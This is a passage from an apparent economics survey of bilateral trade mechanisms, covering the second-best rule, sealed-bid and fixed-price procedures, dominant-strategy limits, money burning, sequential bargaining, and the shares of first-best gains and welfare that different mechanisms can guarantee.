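Damage can raise welfare, however, only if it hurts some lower-value seller more than it hurts the highest-value one. Manea and Maskin give the example of a private aeroplane with a navigation device that works only in the seller's region. The buyer lives elsewhere and does not need the device, and a seller who is a keen pilot has other equipment, so removing the device mainly affects sellers who value the aeroplane less. If the damage instead hurts the highest-value seller most, the designer has to pay this seller more to take part, which costs more than the damage saves in rents.

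The amount of damage also matters. Reducing s1 from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers total value from 2.992 to 2.986, because the low-value seller still keeps the object fairly often and it is now worth less. The designer would therefore need to know in detail how the damage affects each type, so the example is better treated as evidence that the standard solution can be improved in principle than as a practical recommendation.

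For continuous distributions, Manea and Maskin rule out burning money in general. They rule out withholding the object, or damaging it for the buyer, only under extra conditions on virtual values. Whether these conditions are necessary is an open question.

### How the second best depends on welfare weights

The second-best rule maximises the sum of the buyer's and seller's expected gains, so it gives their gains equal weight. It also averages over types, so a large gain to one type can offset a small loss to another. Other welfare criteria lead to different trading rules.

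In *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, Holmstrom and Myerson (1983) compare six concepts of efficiency, which differ in when welfare is measured (ex ante, interim or ex post) and in whether incentive constraints are included. A feasible mechanism is interim efficient if no other feasible mechanism makes some type better off without making any type worse off. This standard does not require averaging over types, so it suits traders who already know their values.

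A fixed price of 1/2 fails this test in the uniform example. A buyer with value b above 1/2 expects a gain of (b − 1/2)/2 from the fixed price and (b − 1/4)²/2 from the second-best rule. The difference is (b − 3/4)²/2, which is never negative. Buyers with values between 1/4 and 1/2 also gain, because they never trade at the fixed price but sometimes trade under the second-best rule. Buyers with lower values get nothing either way. The same holds for sellers by symmetry, so no type would object to replacing the fixed price with the second-best rule.

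Agreement is harder to reach when the alternative is to let the seller make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A seller with value s would ask for (1 + s)/2, for an expected gain of (1 − s)²/4. A seller with value 0.5 would prefer to make the offer, which gives an expected gain of 0.063, compared with 0.031 under the second-best rule. A seller with value 0 would prefer the second-best rule, which gives 0.281, compared with 0.25 from the offer. Neither procedure is better for every type, so interim efficiency alone is not enough to choose between them. Holmstrom and Myerson even give an example in which everyone votes against a rule that is efficient given the incentive constraints.

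Williams (1987), in *Efficient performance in two agent bargaining*, studied the case where the designer weights the two traders' gains differently. As Larsen explains, varying the weights traces out a frontier that shows the highest expected gain one trader can get for any given expected gain of the other. The second best is the point on this frontier with equal weights.

Loertscher and Marx show how the weights enter the trading rule. Let w_S and w_B be the weights and ρ the value the designer places on a unit of budget surplus. The single number a then becomes two:

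a_S = 1 − w_S/ρ for the seller, and

a_B = 1 − w_B/ρ for the buyer.

A trader with a higher weight has a smaller correction, because the designer minds less about leaving rents to that trader. With equal weights of 1 and ρ = 1 + λ, both numbers equal λ/(1 + λ), as before. If only the seller counts, a_S is 0 and a_B is 1, so trade takes place when φ(b) ≥ s. This is the outcome of the seller's best take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the uniform example, three points on the frontier are:

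| Who counts | Trade when | Probability of trade | Seller's expected gain | Buyer's expected gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the seller | b ≥ (1 + s)/2 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.125 |
| Both equally | b ≥ s + 1/4 | 0.281 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.141 |
| Only the buyer | b ≥ 2s | 0.250 | 0.042 | 0.083 | 0.125 |

Moving from equal weights to the seller's preferred rule raises the seller's gain by 0.013 and lowers the buyer's by 0.029. If values were public, the designer could favour the seller by raising the price, without reducing total gains. With private values, the seller can get a larger share only by excluding some buyers. Unequal weights can therefore rule out the first best even where ownership would permit it. Loertscher and Marx show that when two partners' ranges of values overlap, the optimal rule reaches the first best only if their weights are equal, however they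 divide the asset.

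## Choosing a usable trading procedure

The second-best rule is hard for two people to use on their own. The gap it requires between b and s depends on the priors, so somebody has to know the priors, solve for the rule and collect honest reports. Most traders instead exchange bids, make offers or accept a posted price. In the uniform example, we can compare the gains from these procedures directly with the second-best gains of 9/64.

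### Split-the-difference bidding

In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) analysed a procedure that needs only a sealed ask from the seller and a sealed bid from the buyer. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Otherwise the seller keeps the object.

Neither trader has reason to write down their true value, so we have to look for an equilibrium. Suppose the seller expects bids to be uniform up to some highest bid H. An ask of p succeeds against bids between p and H, which average (p + H)/2. The price lies halfway between the ask and the bid, so it averages (3p + H)/4. The seller therefore chooses p to maximise

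((3p + H)/4 − s)(H − p)

which gives p = 2s/3 + H/3. If the buyer expects asks to be uniform from some lowest ask L upwards, the same steps give a best bid of 2b/3 + L/3. The lowest ask comes from a seller with value 0, so L = H/3. The highest bid comes from a buyer with value 1, so H = 2/3 + L/3. Solving the two equations gives L = 1/4 and H = 3/4, and the strategies are

seller's ask = 2s/3 + 1/4

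buyer's bid = 2b/3 + 1/12

Both strategies are linear, so uniformly distributed values produce uniformly distributed offers, as each trader expected. For example, a seller with value 0.3 asks 0.45 and a buyer with value 0.6 bids 0.48, so they trade at about 0.47. A seller with value 0.5 asks 0.58 and a buyer with value 0.7 bids 0.55, so they do not trade, even though trading would have produced a gain of 0.2.

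The bid reaches the ask exactly when b is at least s + 1/4, which is the second-best rule, as Myerson and Satterthwaite pointed out. Two traders submitting sealed offers can therefore do as well as the best feasible mechanism, provided that they play this equilibrium.

However, the game has many other equilibria. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (Leininger, Linhart and Radner, 1989) describes two infinite families of them for uniform priors, one with smooth strategies and one with step strategies. Their efficiency ranges from the second best down to zero. In the simplest step equilibria, both sides treat some number p as the going price. Sellers with values up to p ask p and all others ask 1, while buyers with values of at least p bid p and all others bid 0. If p is 0.9, expected gains are 0.045, about a third of the second best. In the worst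 equilibrium, every seller asks 1 and every buyer bids 0, so they never trade.

Nothing in the rules leads traders to use the linear strategies. Leininger and colleagues found this discouraging for practical use, but thought the procedure might still work if people bid linearly anyway. The laboratory subjects in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* bid approximately linearly.

The optimality of the linear equilibrium also depends on the uniform priors. In *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction*, Satterthwaite and Williams (1989) studied a more general version in which the price is k times the bid plus (1 − k) times the ask. They proved that, for all but exceptional priors, the equilibria they study are inefficient ex ante, meaning that some other feasible mechanism would raise one trader's expected gain without lowering the other's.

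Even a simple shift in the buyer's range can stop the linear strategies from being an equilibrium. If b is uniform on [1/2, 3/2] instead, the steps above give asks of 2s/3 + 3/8 and bids of 2b/3 + 1/8. A seller with value 0 would then ask 0.375, although no buyer bids less than 0.458, so this seller could ask more without losing a sale.

### Take-it-or-leave-it offers and fixed prices

When k is 0, the seller's ask alone determines the price. The buyer then has no reason to understate b, so the auction becomes a take-it-or-leave-it offer by the seller. In the uniform example, the seller asks (1 + s)/2, as before, and gets two-thirds of the expected gains of 1/8. When k is 1, the buyer makes the offer, b/2, and gets two-thirds of the same expected gains.

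The traders can also toss a coin to decide who makes the offer, a procedure that Liu and colleagues call the random-offerer mechanism. Expected gains are still 1/8, but each trader now expects half of them. The procedure guarantees a constant share of first-best gains for all independent priors, which no fixed-price rule can do.

A fixed price p leads to trade when s is below p and b is above it. McAfee derives the expected gains for any independent priors:

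F_S(p)·∫ (1 − F_B(t)) dt (from p upwards) + (1 − F_B(p))·∫ F_S(t) dt (up to p)

The first term is the buyer's expected gain and the second is the seller's. In the uniform example they are p(1 − p)²/2 and (1 − p)p²/2, which add up to p(1 − p)/2. The best price is therefore 1/2, and it also gives expected gains of 1/8.

| Procedure, uniform example | Probability of trade | Seller's expected gain | Buyer's expected gain | Total | Share of first best |
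|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-the-difference, linear equilibrium | 0.281 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.141 | 84% |
| Seller makes the offer | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.125 | 75% |
| Coin toss decides who makes the offer | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 75% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 75% |

The last three procedures give the same total but lead to different trades. A seller with value 0.4 and a buyer with value 0.6 trade at the fixed price, but neither would make an offer that the other accepts. A seller with value 0.6 and a buyer with value 0.9 cannot trade at 1/2, but they trade if the seller makes the offer, because the seller asks 0.8.

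The procedures also differ in how much mistakes about the priors reduce the gains from trade. If the seller wrongly believes that the buyer's value is uniform on [0, 1.5], the seller asks 0.75 + s/2. Total expected gains then fall from 0.125 to 0.047, and the seller's own expected gain falls by half. Somebody with the same wrong belief who chose a fixed price to maximise total gains would set it at 0.75, and total expected gains would be 0.094. Total gains fall less with the fixed price because the mistake affects only one number, while the mistaken seller asks too much at every value.

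McAfee also points out that traders are unlikely to make mistakes with a fixed price, because the best strategy is simple, familiar and obvious. Each trader only has to compare the price with their own value. In split-the-difference bidding, both traders need to know the priors and expect the same equilibrium.

### What dominant strategies cost

At a fixed price, honesty is the best choice whatever the other trader does. *Robust Trading Mechanisms* (Hagerty and Rogerson, 1987) shows that keeping this property while allowing more trade is essentially impossible if the budget must balance exactly and traders can withdraw ex post. Under those conditions, only fixed prices, possibly drawn at random, have this property.

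The reason is easiest to see without lotteries. Suppose a mechanism with dominant strategies lets a seller with value 0.1 trade with a buyer with value 0.4, and a seller with value 0.6 trade with a buyer with value 0.9. No single price allows both trades. When the seller with value 0.1 meets the buyer with value 0.9, the mechanism can charge the buyer at most 0.4, because the buyer could claim a value of 0.4 and pay no more than that. It must pay the seller at least 0.6, because the seller could claim a value of 0.6 and receive at least that much. The mechanism therefore runs a deficit of at least 0.2.

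With lotteries, the argument uses the information rents again. Under dominant strategies, the gain from each pair of values must cover the rents for that pair, so averages no longer help. With exact budget balance, every pair with b above s must satisfy

(b − s)·q(s,b) = ∫ q(s,t) dt + ∫ q(t,b) dt, both for t from s to b

The left side is the expected gain from trade for this pair. The first integral is the buyer's rent and the second is the seller's.

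If q is smooth and falls to zero as b approaches s, differentiating both sides with respect to b shows that when b rises slightly, the increase in q(s,b) must equal the average increase in q(t,b) over all seller values t between s and b. This can hold for every s only if the increase does not depend on s. So q(s,b) = H(b) − H(s) for some increasing function H. This is the probability that a random price with distribution H falls between s and b.

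Hagerty and Rogerson proved the result for smooth rules, for rules without lotteries and for rules that change in steps. Čopič and Ponsatí (2016), in *Optimal robust bilateral trade*, removed these restrictions. They illustrate the result with a mechanism in which the traders report their values and, if b exceeds s, trade with probability b − s at the midpoint between the reports. A seller who asks for more gets a better price but trades less often, and the two effects cancel at the true value. Although the price depends on the reports, the mechanism gives every pair of traders the same expected gains as a price drawn uniformly from [0,1], because such a price falls between s and b with probability b − s and, when it does, equals the midpoint on average.

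The expected gains from a random price are an average of the gains from the individual prices, so some single price always does at least as well. In the uniform example, the random price yields expected gains of only 1/12, compared with 1/8 from a fixed price of 1/2. Requiring dominant strategies therefore lowers expected gains from the second-best 9/64 to 8/64, a loss of 1/64, or 11%.

In return, the procedure works whatever the traders believe about each other. Čopič and Ponsatí consider a designer who doesn't know the priors and asks only whether another mechanism would be at least as good for both traders at every pair of values. By this standard, every lottery over prices strictly between 0 and 1 is optimal, because changing the lottery always makes a trader worse off at some pair of values. Choosing among these lotteries requires at least a rough idea of the likely values.

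### Burning money to allow more trade

The result changes if the buyer can pay more than the seller receives. The traders lose the difference, so for them it is burned, though in practice it could go to a charity or the treasury. Manea and Maskin showed that burning money never helps under Bayesian incentive compatibility. It does not help dominant-strategy mechanisms without lotteries either, because the mechanism in the example above would still run a deficit when the seller with value 0.1 met the buyer with value 0.9.

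A trading mechanism that uses lotteries can yield more expected gains than any posted price. Schwartz and Wen (2018) gave an example in *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade*. The values in their example were correlated, and they suspected that the correlation was essential. In November 2026, Babaioff and colleagues proved that correlation is not necessary.

Suppose the seller's value is 0 or 0.51 and the buyer's is 0.49 or 1, all equally likely and independent. Other values between 0 and 1 are possible but very rare, and honesty must be a dominant strategy for traders with those values too. A fixed price can allow trade between the seller with value 0 and the buyer with value 0.49, or between the seller with value 0.51 and the buyer with value 1, but not both. The best fixed price therefore gives the traders expected gains of (0.49 + 1)/4 ≈ 0.373, which is 75%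 of the first best.

The alternative mechanism sorts sellers into low (up to 0.41), middle (above 0.41 and up to 0.51) and high. It sorts buyers into high (at least 0.59), middle (at least 0.49 but below 0.59) and low. A low seller always trades with a high buyer. A low seller trades with a middle buyer 90% of the time, and so does a middle seller with a high buyer. No other pairs trade. For the four likely pairs, this gives:

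| Seller's value | Buyer's value | Probability of trade | Buyer pays if they trade | Seller receives if they trade | Traders' expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.369 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.369 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0 | – | – | 0 |

Without lotteries, the third pair would cause a deficit. The buyer could get the object 90% of the time by claiming a value of 0.49, so the mechanism can charge only 0.49 for that part of the trade. The seller could likewise claim a value of 0.51, so the mechanism must pay the seller 0.51 for the same part and loses 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. Only a high buyer facing a low seller gets the remaining 10%, so the mechanism can charge 0.59 for this part and pay the seller 0.41. This brings in 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018, which exactly covers the loss. If the first two pairs always traded, there would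 be no remaining 10% to cover it.

The mechanism burns 0.08 whenever one of the first two pairs trades. After this loss, the traders' expected gains are 0.435, or 88% of the first best. Each trader expects to gain 0.217, compared with 0.186 from a coin toss between fixed prices of 0.49 and 0.51.

Babaioff and colleagues extend the idea to long chains of such pairs. They divide the range of values with a grid, and the probability of trade grows by a constant factor with each grid step between the seller's value and the buyer's. In one example, with grid points at 0, 3/8, 1/2, 5/8 and 1, pairs one step apart trade with probability 0.51. No single price allows more than one of these four pairs to trade, so under a lottery over fixed prices their average probability of trade is at most 0.25.

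The mechanism burns the whole gain from pairs one step apart, so the traders profit only from pairs two or more steps apart. With a suitable grid, they keep more than half of the gain from each of these. Babaioff and colleagues then choose independent priors under which almost all potential gains come from pairs exactly two steps apart, spread evenly along a long grid. Any fixed price lets only a few of these pairs trade. Burning money can therefore give each trader as large an advantage over a fixed price as desired.

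Money burning cannot guarantee any constant share of first-best gains across all priors, even if the burned money counts as a gain. When the potential gains come from very many pairs that each gain little, a substantial share of those pairs must trade. Avoiding a deficit then requires a higher average probability of trade for pairs with larger gains, and a higher one again for pairs with even larger gains, until the required probability exceeds 1.

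The priors that produce the largest advantages are also unusual. Under them, most sellers have values near the top of the grid, most buyers have values near the bottom, and the grid points lie further and further apart. Traders with dominant strategies don't need to know any of this, but a designer who wants to do better than a fixed price must still know the priors well enough to choose the grid.

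### Bargaining over time

Every procedure so far ends after one round, but the traders may want to continue. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, calculate how often this problem arises in the linear equilibrium of split-the-difference bidding. With probability 7/32, the offers reveal a gain between 0 and 1/4, and the traders must give up a deal that both know is worthwhile. With probability 7/16, s is above 3/4 or b is below 1/4, so at least one trader knows before bidding that they will get nothing and has reason to suggest a different procedure.

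A take-it-or-leave-it offer raises the same difficulty. A seller with value 0 asks 0.5 and, if the buyer declines, learns that the buyer's value b is below 0.5. The seller would now like to ask 0.25. But a buyer with value 0.55 who expects this will decline the first offer, since waiting raises the gain from 0.05 to 0.30. Cramton (1985), in *Sequential Bargaining Mechanisms*, therefore also requires that negotiations continue as long as the bargainers expect to gain from continuing.

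In sequential bargaining, delay reduces the gains from trade, as refusing to trade does in a one-round mechanism. If both traders discount the future at rate r, a trade after t years is worth e^(−rt) times as much to each of them as the same trade today. At a rate of 10%, trading in two years is equivalent to trading today with probability 0.82. Ausubel and colleagues explain that the results for one-round mechanisms therefore also apply to sequential bargaining, with e^(−rt) in place of the probability of trade. In the uniform example, no sequence of offers and counteroffers can give expected gains above 9/64.

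Sequential bargaining can, however, come close to this kind of limit without requiring anyone to walk away. *Efficient Sequential Bargaining* (Ausubel and Deneckere, 1993) studies games in which only one side makes offers. It gives the seller's gain a weight λ and the buyer's a weight 1 − λ, and compares the equilibria with the best one-round mechanism for the same weights. If λ is close enough to 0 or 1, some equilibria come as close as desired to that mechanism. The main condition concerns the shape of the priors. In one class of examples, the result holds for every λ, including equal weights.

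McAfee notes that these equilibria do not improve on Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit. They change the form of the loss, because the traders eventually complete the worthwhile trades but lose part of the gain by waiting. The result also shows only that good equilibria exist, so the traders must still find a way to reach one.

Delay is equivalent to a lower probability of trade only if both sides are equally patient. Cramton shows that if the seller is less patient than the buyer, some sequential procedures give higher expected gains than the best one-round mechanism. If the buyer is less patient, a one-round mechanism is best.

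Traders who want to avoid delay can try to commit themselves. Basford, Condorelli and Kasyap (2026), in *Commitment via Third-Party Contracts in Bilateral Trade*, study a seller who signs a public, binding contract with an outsider before the buyer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The contract sets payments that depend on the buyer's offer and on whether trade occurs. They prove that such contracts can achieve exactly what the seller could achieve by publicly committing to a rule that specifies which prices to accept at each cost.

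A well-meaning intermediary is less effective if it cannot commit to a trading rule. An intermediary who wants to maximise gains and learns that b is slightly above s will recommend the trade, even though the second-best rule would block it. *Bilateral trade with a benevolent intermediary* (2021) shows that such an intermediary does better to let the traders choose from a finite list of messages, because less precise information makes it easier to refuse a trade credibly. The resulting gains are at least as high as those from the best fixed price (8/64 in the uniform example) but always below the second best (9/64).

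## Measuring the loss

In the uniform example, the second-best rule achieves 27/32 of first-best expected gains, and the traders lose the rest because their values are private. The ratio of second-best to first-best gains can be compared across priors because it stays the same if all values double or rise by the same amount. Recent work has established how low this ratio can fall and what share of first-best gains some simple procedures always achieve.

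### Gains and total welfare

Another possible yardstick is total welfare, which is the object's value to whoever ends up with it. This is s if the seller keeps the object and b if the buyer gets it, so expected welfare equals the seller's average value plus the expected gains. In the uniform example the seller's average value is 1/2, which makes every rule look better:

| Rule, uniform example | Expected gains | Share of first-best gains | Expected welfare | Share of first-best welfare |
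|---|---|---|---|---|
| First best | 0.167 | 100% | 0.667 | 100% |
| Second best | 0.141 | 84% | 0.641 | 96% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | 0.125 | 75% | 0.625 | 94% |
| No trade | 0 | 0% | 0.500 | 75% |

A rule that never allows trade achieves three-quarters of first-best welfare. If the object also had a scrap value of 1 to either party, on top of s or b, that rule would achieve 90% of first-best welfare and the second best would achieve 98%, although the gains from trade would be unchanged.

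In general, if first-best gains are κ times the seller's average value and a rule secures a share r of them, its share of first-best welfare is

(1 + rκ)/(1 + κ)

This is never less than r, so, as Babaioff and colleagues point out, a guaranteed share of gains is also a guaranteed share of welfare. The reverse does not hold, because a rule can achieve nearly all of the welfare but almost none of the gains when κ is small. Gains are usually the better measure for comparing trading rules, since the seller has the initial value under any rule. Welfare shows how much the choice of rule matters relative to the object's total value.

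### The guarantee of one half

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues proved that the second best achieves at least half of first-best gains when the two values are independent and non-negative and first-best gains are finite, and that no larger share can be guaranteed under these conditions. Earlier results had placed the guaranteed share between 0.317 and 0.736.

The proof first replaces the priors with finite grids, rounding every seller's value up to the next grid point and every buyer's value down. This slightly understates the gains from trade. Any rule that is feasible for the rounded values is also feasible for the original ones and yields gains at least as large. Rounding lowers first-best gains by at most two grid steps, so a share of first-best gains that can be achieved on every grid can be achieved for all priors.

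Since second-best gains on a grid equal the lowest of the Lagrangian bounds, it is enough to find, for each multiplier λ, a rule q with

expected gains + λ·Λ(q) ≥ 1/2 × first-best gains

The rule may be different for each λ and may run a deficit. Liu and colleagues then fix the seller's prior and look for a rule that works for every possible prior of the buyer. If values are whole numbers, the left side minus the right side is the average, over the buyer's values, of

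H(b) = Σ f_S(s)·[(b − s)((1 + λ)q(s,b) − 1/2) − λ·Σ q(s′,b) − λ·Σ q(s,b′)]

Here f_S(s) is the probability of seller value s, the outer sum covers all s below b, and the inner sums cover all s′ and b′ strictly between s and b. The first term compares the gains from trade with the target of one half. The other two subtract the information rents of the seller and the buyer. Since H(b) does not depend on how likely each buyer value is, a rule that makes every H(b) non-negative works for all buyer priors.

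A greedy construction finds such a rule by going through the buyer's values in increasing order. For each b, it copies the trade probabilities from the previous buyer value. If H(b) is negative, it raises the probability of trade with the lowest-value seller until H(b) reaches zero, and moves on to the next seller if that probability reaches 1 first. For example, let λ be 1 and let the seller's value be 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4:

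| Buyer's value | H(b) after copying | Trade with seller 0 | Trade with seller 1 | Trade with sellers 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.050 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.125 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.244 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.403 | 1 | 0.34 | 0 |

A buyer with value 1 can gain only from seller 0, so H(1) is zero when 2q − 1/2 = 0, or q = 1/4. A buyer with value 2 could also gain from seller 1 and must receive a rent because buyers with value 1 sometimes trade, so the required probability rises to 0.56.

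The construction would fail if it ran out of sellers with values below b, or if it reached a seller whose virtual cost was so high that more trade would lower H(b). Trade at low buyer values makes failure more likely because it raises the rents of all buyers with higher values. To rule out failure, Liu and colleagues first show that whenever H(b) reaches zero, the rest of the construction depends on earlier steps only through how far it has moved up the list of sellers. The further up it has moved, the more trade it has committed to and the closer it is to failure.

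Suppose some list of seller types causes a failure, and take the shortest such list. Removing the lowest type above zero gives a shorter list. The run on this shorter list either fails at once or soon commits to more trade than the original run had at the same stage, so it fails later. In both cases a shorter list causes a failure, which contradicts the choice of the original list as the shortest.

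The target of one half matters while the construction uses only the lowest-value seller, because the required probability of trade is then proportional to the target. In the hardest cases, this probability approaches twice the target as λ grows, so a target above one half would sometimes require a probability above 1.

### Priors that lose half of the gains

The largest losses arise when a single profitable pair has to pay for many other trades. *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets* by Liu and colleagues gives a two-type example. The buyer's value is 1 with probability 1/25 and 0.01 otherwise, and the seller's is 0 with probability 1/25 and 0.99 otherwise. In 625 meetings, a buyer with value 1 meets a seller with value 0 once on average. Their trade gains 1 and adds 1 to the budget. Another 48 meetings offer a gain of only 0.01 each, and each trade uses 0.03125 of the budget because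 of the rents it creates. The budget therefore covers only 32 of the 48. Total gains are 1.32 out of a possible 1.48, or 89%.

To prove that one half is the exact guarantee, Liu and colleagues spread the small gains over a continuous range. Their priors have two parameters, which we can call k and c. The buyer's value lies between 0 and 1 and is at least b with probability

(kc/(kc + (1 + k)b))^(k/(1+k))

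The prior on the seller's value mirrors the prior on the buyer's, so 1 − s has the same distribution as b. A small fraction of buyers have a value of exactly 1, and the same fraction of sellers have a value of exactly 0.

With k = 1 and c = 2/99, the formula simplifies to 1/√(1 + 99b). One buyer in ten then has a value of 1, and half have values below about 0.03. The virtual value is −(b + 0.02) for every buyer with a value below 1, and the virtual cost is 2.02 − s for every seller with a value above 0. Only trades between a buyer with value 1 and a seller with value 0 bring in money. If just one of the two has such a value, the trade uses slightly more money than its gains. If neither does, the trade uses at least three times its gains, so the second-best rule never allows it.

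The rule spends its budget on the trades with the largest gains per unit of money. The seller with value 0 sells to buyers with values of at least 0.257, and the buyer with value 1 buys from sellers with values up to 0.743:

| Pair | Share of first-best gains | Secured by the second best |
|---|---|---|
| Seller at 0, buyer at 1 | 36% | 36% |
| Seller at 0, buyer below 1 | 30% | 17% |
| Seller above 0, buyer at 1 | 30% | 17% |
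| Seller above 0, buyer below 1 | 5% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 71% |

Larger values of k and smaller values of c increase the loss. As c approaches zero, each unit of money pays for about k units of gains from trades in which only one party has an extreme value. The profitable pair creates one unit of gains and brings in one unit of money, so second-best gains are 1 + k units. But the trades with one extreme value offer 2k units, of which the rule can afford only half:

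| k, with c close to 0 | First-best gains, in units | Second-best gains, in units | Ratio | Lowest buyer value that trades with seller 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.14 | 2 | 64% | 1/4 |
| 4 | 9.50 | 5 | 53% | 1/32 |
| 9 | 19.71 | 10 | 51% | 1/1024 |

The ratio approaches one half as k grows only if c is already extremely small. If k grows without limit while c stays at 0.01, the ratio approaches 86%, and this limit is closer to 100% for smaller values of c. Half of the gains are therefore lost only if the priors have a very particular shape.

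### Better guarantees for restricted priors

A common restriction is that the buyer's hazard rate, f_B(b)/(1 − F_B(b)), is monotone, meaning that it never falls as b rises. The hazard rate measures how likely the buyer's value is to be just above b, given that it is at least b. It rises under uniform priors and is constant under exponential ones. In the family that loses half of the gains, it is k/(kc + (1 + k)b), which falls as b rises.

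The correction in the buyer's virtual value is the inverse of the hazard rate, so it never grows as b rises if the hazard rate is monotone. *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets* proves that under this condition the second best secures at least 72.5% of first-best gains, whatever the seller's prior, and that no higher share can be guaranteed for bounded values. The share is closest to this minimum when the buyer's hazard rate is constant up to a cap and most sellers' values lie just below the cap.

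Limiting the number of types also helps. If the buyer has two possible values and the seller at most m, Liu and colleagues show that the exact guaranteed share is 1 divided by the highest value of

1 + a − a² − a^m

for a between 0 and 1, where a = λ/(1 + λ) as before. With two types on each side, the highest value is 9/8, at a = 1/4, so the second best secures at least 8/9 of first-best gains. The 89% in the two-type example above is therefore almost as low as possible. The guarantee falls to 27/32 with three seller types and approaches 4/5 as their number grows. The same figures apply if the seller has two types and the buyer has m, so both sides need at least three types for the loss to exceed one-fifth.

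### How much random offers secure

If a coin toss decides who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the traders secure at least half of second-best gains. The Lagrangian with λ = 1 shows why, because its terms can be rearranged:

(b − s) + (φ(b) − ψ(s)) = (φ(b) − s) + (b − ψ(s))

The average of φ(b) − s over all trades is the most profit a seller could make from them, and the average of b − ψ(s) is the most a buyer could make. The Lagrangian therefore cannot exceed the profit from the seller's best offer plus the profit from the buyer's best offer. Each profit is at most the total gains from the corresponding offer. The maximised Lagrangian is at least as large as the second-best gains, so the second-best gains are at most twice the gains from random offers.

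Together with the theorem on the second best, this implies a guarantee of one-quarter of first-best gains, but direct proofs give stronger guarantees. Deng, Mao, Sivan and Wang proved the first constant guarantee, 1/8.23 or about 12%, in 2022, and Fei raised it to 31.8% in the same year. *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (Jo, 2026) improved it slightly to 1/π. The best guarantee so far is 1/e, or 36.8%, which Bei, Wu and Zhou proved in *The Power of Simple Mechanisms* (2026).

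In 2021, Babaioff, Dobzinski and Kupfer found a counterexample to economists' conjecture that random offers always secure half of first-best gains. Later counterexamples, including one found by an AI-guided search, lowered the share further. *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (Shang and Chen, 2026) gives the lowest known share, 43.7%. The exact guarantee therefore lies between 36.8% and 43.7%.

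These examples use priors that make both traders ask for too much. Suppose the seller's value is at most s with probability 0.1/(1 − s), for s up to 0.9. A buyer with value 0.8 who offers 0.5 gains 0.3 with probability 0.2, or 0.06 on average. Offering 0 gains 0.8 with probability 0.1, or 0.08 on average, so the buyer offers 0. Suppose also that the probability that the buyer's value is at least p is proportional to 1/p, up to a highest value of 1. Every seller then does best to ask 1. A seller with value 0.2 and a buyer with value 0.8 therefore never trade, whoever makes the offer.

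This construction alone cannot reduce the share below one half. Shang and Chen replace the group of sellers whose value is 0 with a scaled-down copy of the whole seller distribution, then repeat the step inside each copy. The losses at different scales add up and reduce the share to 43.7%.

### How much fixed prices secure

A fixed price can do well if buyers usually value the object more than sellers do. McAfee proves that a price p secures at least a share

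min{F_S(p), 1 − F_B(p)}

of first-best gains. To see this, recall that the gains at price p are F_S(p) times the area under 1 − F_B above p, plus 1 − F_B(p) times the area under F_S below p. These two areas add up to at least the first-best gains, which are the area under the product F_S(t)(1 − F_B(t)), because neither factor exceeds 1. If the buyer's median value is above the seller's, any price between the two medians therefore secures at least half of first-best gains. When both values are exponential with mean 1, the best price is 1. It secures 74% of first-best gains, or 86% of the second best.

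Without such a condition, the share can be arbitrarily small. Suppose the buyer's value is at least t with probability e^(−t), and the seller's is at most t with probability e^(t−H), for t between 0 and some large number H. The product of the two probabilities is e^(−H) at every t, so first-best gains are H·e^(−H). The gains at a price p are

e^(−H)·(2 − e^(−p) − e^(p−H))

which is always less than 2e^(−H). No fixed price can secure more than a share 2/H of first-best gains, which is 10% when H is 20.

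Take-it-or-leave-it offers do much better than a fixed price with these priors. For most values, the seller's best ask is s + 1 and the buyer's best offer is b − 1. Because offers vary with the trader's own value, trades occur throughout the range, whereas a fixed price allows trade only when the two values lie on either side of it. When H is large, random offers achieve about 2/e, or 74%, of first-best gains. The second best achieves at least as much because random offers are feasible.

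In the same example, the loss looks small when measured against welfare. With H = 20, the seller's average value is 19 and first-best gains are about 0.00000004, so even a rule that forbids trade achieves almost all of the first-best welfare.

*The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best fixed price secures at least 73.8% of first-best welfare for all independent priors, and that no higher guarantee is possible. Jiang, Gao and Cai independently found the same number. In the worst cases, nearly all buyers have ordinary values, but a tiny fraction value the object enormously. A low price excludes sellers with high values, who could have sold to these rare buyers, while a high price excludes the ordinary buyers.

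Lin and colleagues also calculate the guaranteed share of gains for each κ, the ratio of first-best gains to the seller's average value. The formula given earlier converts these shares into welfare:

| First-best gains relative to seller's average value | Guaranteed share of gains | Guaranteed share of welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 64% | 74% |
| 1 | 54% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 94% |
| 0.01 | 26% | 99% |

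As the potential gains shrink, a fixed price guarantees a smaller share of them, but its share of welfare approaches 100%. For very small κ, the guaranteed share of gains is close to 2/ln(1/κ). The exponential example above has almost exactly this share, so it is close to the worst case for its size.

Dominant-strategy mechanisms with exact budget balance and ex post participation cannot guarantee more welfare than fixed prices, because they amount to fixed prices drawn at random. Bayesian mechanisms can guarantee more. In *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade*, Dobzinski and Shaulker (2026) show that letting the buyer make an offer, subject to a suitable reserve price, guarantees at least 74.6% of first-best welfare. The second best therefore achieves at least this share.

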